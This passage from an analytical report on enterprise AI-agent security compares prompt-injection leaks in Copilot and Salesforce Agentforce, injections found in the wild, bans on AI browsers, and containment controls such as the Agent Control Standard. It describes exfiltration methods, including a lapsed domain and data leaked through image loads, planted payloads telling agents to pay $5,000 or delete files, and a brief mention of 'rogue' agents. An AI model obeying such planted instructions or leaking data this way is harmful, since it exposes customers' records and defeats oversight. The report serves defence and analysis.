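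Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into the company's office software, has leaked data as well. Zenity describes EchoLeak, a June 2025 demonstration in which a crafted email made Copilot leak data. A year later, Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reported another flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich published *ReLeak*, which describes three more ways to extract data that begin with an email and require no click. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells network and AI security.

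Almost all of these reports come from companies that profit from concern about agents. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), specialists in Microsoft's software say they are instinctively suspicious of such reports because so many are overhyped, but they still found Zenity's "sobering reading". Salesforce and Microsoft changed their products in response to the reports, which supports that judgement.

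Repeated flaws do not by themselves prove that patching is futile. Ordinary web browsers have needed security fixes for decades, and companies sensibly keep using them. Each repair to Agentforce also made the next theft harder. ForcedLeak depended on a domain that anyone could buy and an image trick that Zenity traces to a June 2023 demonstration against Microsoft's Bing, while SalesBleed needed a less obvious channel.

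The repairs do not address the leaks' common cause. The agent still reads strangers' text, can still follow instructions in it and can still reach other customers' records. An attacker therefore needs only one way to get data out that the vendor has missed, and each tool a company adds to an agent may create another. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* made the same point about a Copilot patch, which closed one documented path but left the underlying design unchanged.

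Vendors also took weeks to fix these faults. Salesforce began enforcing trusted addresses six weeks after Noma's report, and Microsoft took just over seven weeks to patch ShareLeak. Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026, and Salesforce finished the fix on 18 August. Customers could not patch the faults themselves, because the vendors run the affected services. They could have limited their losses beforehand only by giving the agent access to less data or fewer ways to send it out.

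### Hidden instructions in real attacks

Two companies looked for signs that criminals had acted on these reports. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most matches were articles explaining prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

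Most of the genuine injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep agents away. A few were written to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and many looked like experiments by the site's owner. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gave no totals, so that could be a rise from a very small number.

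*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which Sewani wrote for the data security vendor Forcepoint, reported a smaller hunt that same month. One of the ten pages told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another told them to delete files. Others were closer to jokes, such as one that asked for a poem about corn and one that told agents to repeat the word "cows" in any summary.

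Only one of the ten asked for secret data, an API key (a password that programs use). The same text told the agent not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection and that "a real-world action executes". The examples support the first claim, at least for the payment scams, but they do not show an agent obeying any of the instructions, and Sewani names no victim.

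Both searches also looked where an attack like ForcedLeak would not appear, because its instructions sit in a form entry inside a company's private database, which no web archive copies. Salesforce could learn far more by scanning stored Web-to-Lead entries for text addressed to agents. It could then publish how many such entries it found, how many an agent had read and whether any data leaked afterwards.

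Google's and Forcepoint's posts and Poireault's account of SalesBleed identify no company that lost data to an injected agent. The evidence from Agentforce and Copilot Studio comes from leaks that researchers caused on purpose. It shows that outsiders could have taken customer data by these routes, but not how often anyone has. Cases could have gone unreported here too, since the only trace of a leak could be one odd lead among thousands and an image that failed to load.

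### Leaks that a browser ban would miss

Agentforce and Copilot Studio are platforms for building agents that run on Salesforce's and Microsoft's servers. Neither is a browser, by Gartner's definition or any other. In Noma's test, the data was sent out when the image loaded, which can happen in any ordinary browser. A company that had blocked Comet and Atlas and switched off every assistant in Chrome and Edge would have been just as exposed to ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and ShareLeak.

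Gartner's advice was about AI browsers, so these leaks from enterprise agents do not prove it wrong. A ban could help a little, because an AI browser open on the same lead would also read the attacker's text, and would do so under an employee's login, but the company's own sales agent would still read that text.

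## Blocking compared with limiting what agents can do

A company that blocks an AI tool tries to keep it off company computers and networks. Containment means allowing the tool but restricting what it can read, change and send, so that an attacker who deceives the model gains little. A company can do both, for example by banning Comet while running a tightly restricted agent in its sales software.

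### How a block works and what gets past it

Administrators can stop employees from installing an AI browser on company laptops by withholding the right to install software or by allowing only approved programs. They can also disable the browser's assistant by blocking lookups of its back end's domain name on the network, because the assistant has to contact the back end to answer a request. *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) describes an Atakama product that blocks websites in this way and can also restrict uploads, downloads and copying.

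In Edge and Chrome, administrators can switch off the AI features by policy, meaning central settings that users cannot change. Someone has to keep those settings current, since an update may add a feature they do not cover. In September 2026 Google also announced a way for administrators of Chrome Enterprise, its browser for businesses, to act directly on reports of risky AI use. They can block the application or redirect employees to an AI service their company has approved.

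These methods work only on devices and networks the company manages. An employee who opens work email in Comet on a home computer bypasses the company's filter. Randolph Barr of Cequence told TechNewsWorld that "the real exposure emerges" on personal devices, because people try new tools at home and bring the habit to work. Barr also mentioned browser sync, which copies data between a user's devices. If an employee signs in to the same browser account at work and at home, work passwords may be saved on the home computer.

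Extensions can add an agent to an allowed browser, so administrators need a list of approved extensions too. Gary Brickhouse, CISO of the security reseller GuidePoint, told Alspach that plug-ins and malicious code running in browsers are increasingly "an attack path".

Blocking AI browsers also doesn't stop the agents in business software. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban*, a critique of the advice, lists Microsoft 365, Slack, Zoom, Google Workspace, Salesforce and ServiceNow among the products that now include agents, and argues that "you cannot ban Microsoft". That overstates the difficulty, since a company can often decline to buy such an agent or turn it off, though it has to decide product by product.

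### Does a ban drive use out of sight?

Some critics think a ban is both incomplete and harmful, because employees who want the tool will use it where the security team cannot see them. Security Boulevard says users "always find workarounds", and that an employee determined to automate the mandatory training will find or build a tool to do it. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable long-term strategies" and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser instead. Chris Hutchins, the healthcare consultant, warned of shadow IT, technology that employees use without the IT department's knowledge, which leaves security staff unable to tell what data is going where.

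Barr's remarks support this argument less than they seem to, because the home experiments Barr describes come from curiosity and would happen with or without a ban at work. Barr also welcomed Gartner's advice because it drew attention to the gaps in these products.

*Quantifying shadow AI risk in the browser*, a survey report from the browser security vendor Neon Cyber, found that workers who understand their employer's AI policy break it anyway. This is evidence against relying on written rules, but not against technical blocks. Neon Cyber argues for enforcement in the browser.

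Neither Malik nor Security Boulevard measures how much AI browser use continues unseen after a ban. Suppose 300 employees would use an AI browser if the company allowed it, and 60 keep using one on personal devices after a ban. The ban then does more harm than good only if each hidden user is more than five times as risky as an open one. A hidden user could be that risky, because the company cannot check the settings on a home computer or investigate an attack there. But a home computer often has access to fewer company systems. Websites can recognise AI browsers, so a company could measure hidden use by counting them at its login pages before and after a ban.

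Security Boulevard also argues that pasting a document into a chatbot leaks as much as a browser sidebar does. This is true for that one document, but the employee has to choose to paste it, and a chatbot in a separate tab cannot click buttons in the payroll system.

An imperfect block probably still lowers exposure, and it gives companies time to prepare. Companies that blocked in December 2025 now have better attack tests and more central controls to choose from. The delay helps a company much less if it doesn't use the time to find out which agents it already has and what its employees want them for.

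### Containment controls and their costs

The first step in containing an agent is to give it only the permissions its task needs. OWASP advises developers to minimise the number of tools an agent has, what each tool can do and what it is allowed to access, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A sales agent might have no tool for deleting records, an email tool that can save drafts but not send them, and access to one customer's record at a time. Mend.io also recommends credentials that expire quickly, so a stolen login soon stops working.

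A company cannot restrict agents it doesn't know about, and Mend.io believes very few companies have a reliable inventory of theirs. Mend.io sells software that finds agents, so it has an interest in saying so. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), from a seller of identity software, likewise starts with where a company's agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. Permissions are especially hard to limit in an AI browser because the agent acts through the employee's own logged-in accounts. One remedy is a separate browser profile with no access to email, payroll or customer records, though the agent can then do less of the employee's work.

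Restricting the agent to approved sites reduces the hostile text it reads and the places it can send data. The list of approved sites needs maintenance, as the lapsed domain in ForcedLeak showed, and an approved site may contain reviews or comments written by strangers. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security told TechNewsWorld that "URL filtering alone isn't enough". Litty would add scans of downloaded files and data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material leaving the company. Such software recognises a card number more easily than a customer list that an agent has paraphrased or encoded.

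Human confirmation requires an agent to get a person's approval before a consequential act, such as making a payment or emailing an outsider. Mend.io would reserve this check for irreversible actions, which also makes people less likely to approve requests out of habit. Confirmation can miss leaks that don't look like actions. In ForcedLeak, the data leaked when an image loaded, and few designers would think to ask a user to approve an image.

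Companies can go further by keeping untrusted content apart from sensitive data. One agent reads the untrusted text but has no access to company records. It passes only fixed choices, such as a product name from a list, to a second agent that can read the records but never sees the original text. An attacker can still make the first agent choose the wrong product, but can't send instructions to the second. However, many useful tasks require both untrusted content and sensitive data. To answer a customer's complaint using the account history, an assistant has to read both, and any free text passed between the two agents could again carry an attacker's instructions.

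Logging records what the agent read and did, so investigators can trace a leak to the page or form that caused it. Someone has to read the logs, which may fill up with confidential data. Logging also comes too late to prevent the first theft. Neon Cyber's *Concern to control the shadow AI blind spot* makes a similar complaint about other ways of discovering leaks. It recommends disabling copy and paste into AI prompts, a control that browser security vendors sell.

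### OWASP's design advice and the Agent Control Standard

OWASP made containment its main advice in 2026. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the project's leaders telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". They want developers to assume that attackers will eventually get instructions past the model, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when they do.

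The alternative is to filter what goes into and comes out of the model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* says these filters usually rely on another generative AI model to spot suspicious text, and finds this approach inadequate. The second model also reads the attacker's words, so an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

OWASP's advice is mainly for people who build applications. A company that buys an agent can limit it only through the controls the vendor provides, which differ between products. The Agent Control Standard is meant to give agents from different vendors a common set of controls. *Standardizing the control plane for AI agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the standard's first public version to 27 May 2026. By September, its creators had donated it to OWASP.

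The Agent Control Standard defines "hooks", points at which an agent's software must submit its next step to a separate policy check. According to the launch announcement, a hook fires when the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The check then allows, denies or modifies the step. If a sales agent were tricked into emailing 40 customers' addresses to an outsider, the hook would fire before the email tool ran. A rule against sending one customer's details to another could deny the email or remove the addresses.

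The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* also specifies a common log format and an up-to-date list of each agent's components. It says the same policies should work across different agent frameworks, so a company would not have to rewrite its rules for every vendor.

This depends on vendors adding the hooks, and on someone writing rules that detect harmful steps. The Agent Control Standard is also young. The roadmap in one GitHub copy, which may be out of date, leaves a working agent that supports "deny" and "modify" until version 3. Michael Bargury, who co-created the standard, is chief technology officer of Zenity, and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor. Both companies sell agent security, but the standard is free to use under an open-source licence. Buyers should check which "ACS" a vendor supports, because Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*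 is a separate project with the same initials and a similar purpose.

### Secure enterprise browsers

A secure enterprise browser is a customised browser, or an extension to an existing one, that applies a company's security controls to web browsing. It can enforce rules on websites and data, show administrators how employees use web applications, and stop them from entering work passwords on phishing sites. It also helps extend a block on AI browsers to personal devices, because a company can require employees to open its applications in the secure browser even on their own laptops, and refuse connections from Comet or Atlas.

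In April 2025, Gartner (2025) estimated that less than 10% of organisations had adopted a secure enterprise browser, and predicted that 25% would use at least one by 2028. Both figures predate the launch of Atlas, and the second is a forecast, so neither shows how many companies now use these browsers to control AI.

Investors and large vendors expect demand for secure browsers. CrowdStrike agreed in January 2026 to buy the browser security company Seraphic for $420 million, Alspach reports, and the resulting product also covers agentic browsers. An administrator can use a secure browser to ban an AI assistant or to restrict one, but not to control an agent that runs on Salesforce's servers.

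### What security chiefs say and do

The security chiefs quoted in the press mostly want to limit what agents can do, but many of them, including Litty and Brickhouse, work for companies that sell tools for this. Blocking had support before Gartner recommended it. Hurley (2025) reported in November, in *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy*, that IT professionals were considering blocking. One AI specialist told Hurley that nobody knew the right defence because none existed yet.

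By autumn 2026 the discussion had widened to agents in general. In September, *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reported that CISOs were adding guardrails to stop agents with excessive privileges from causing harm. According to *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), executives at security vendors and resellers said in October that cases of "rogue" agents at OpenAI and Anthropic show businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's own safeguards will be enough. The executives conceded that the cases may not apply broadly to companies that aren't testing the most advanced AI models for cybersecurity.

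No sound public survey appears to show how many organisations block, restrict or allow AI browsers. The nearest is a 2026 survey of 400 IT and security professionals in North America, which Google commissioned from the research firm Omdia. Google Cloud reports that 92% of organisations let employees use public generative AI, but a company that permits ChatGPT in an ordinary tab may still ban AI browsers such as Atlas. TechTarget's *Securing AI Usage Starts in the Browser* (2026), the report on that survey, found that only 8% of respondents were "not at all concerned" about leaks through unsanctioned AI applications or browsers. Google sells browser management to businesses, so it benefits from concern about such leaks.

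Cyberhaven, a data security vendor, found at least one Atlas user at 67% of technology companies, 50% of pharmaceutical companies and 40% of financial ones, according to Briefly. These figures measure use rather than policy, so some of those companies may have had a ban that one person ignored. *State of AI Usage*, a report from the browser security vendor LayerX, calls blocking AI outright "no longer realistic" but also reports that only about one in five employees regularly uses an AI assistant each week.

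A useful survey would draw a random sample of organisations and ask separately about AI browsers, the assistants in Edge and Chrome, and agents in business software. It would also ask how each organisation enforces any ban, because some respondents will count a rule in the staff handbook as blocking.

### A hospital and a sales team

Suppose a hospital's doctors keep patient records open in browser tabs while they look up drug interactions or fill in referral forms. As in the payroll example, an AI browser could send this data to its back end even without an attack. Requiring a human to confirm the agent's actions would not prevent this, because the agent only has to read the page. Training helps a little, but Erich Kron of KnowBe4 told TechNewsWorld that without regular reminders, employees get caught up in their work and forget the warning.

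The most important containment control here is separation, which amounts to a block for the records system. The hospital could bar AI assistants from any browser that can open patient records, and allow one in a separate browser for public medical literature. It would also need to stop staff from opening records on unmanaged home computers, perhaps by requiring a secure enterprise browser. Doctors would lose some convenience, such as having an assistant fill in a referral from the open record. If the hospital wants that function, it could choose a service whose back end it has reviewed and whose contract covers patient data.

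Suppose a sales team's agent reads entries from a public web form and drafts replies. A browser ban does not affect this agent, so blocking it would mean turning it off and having people read every entry. That may be reasonable for a team that receives ten entries a day but expensive for one that receives a thousand.

Containment suits this case better because the task needs very little data. The agent can read only one entry and a public price list, and it saves a draft for an employee to send. If an attacker's entry contains instructions to collect other customers' email addresses, the agent has no way to look them up. The attacker might still get it to draft an absurd discount, which the employee would have to notice before sending it.

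Comparing a new lead with past deals is harder to do safely. A second agent could do it using only the lead's industry and company size, chosen from fixed lists. But the sales database also stores free-text answers from earlier forms, and any of these could contain an attack, so the team would have to hide those fields from the second agent too.
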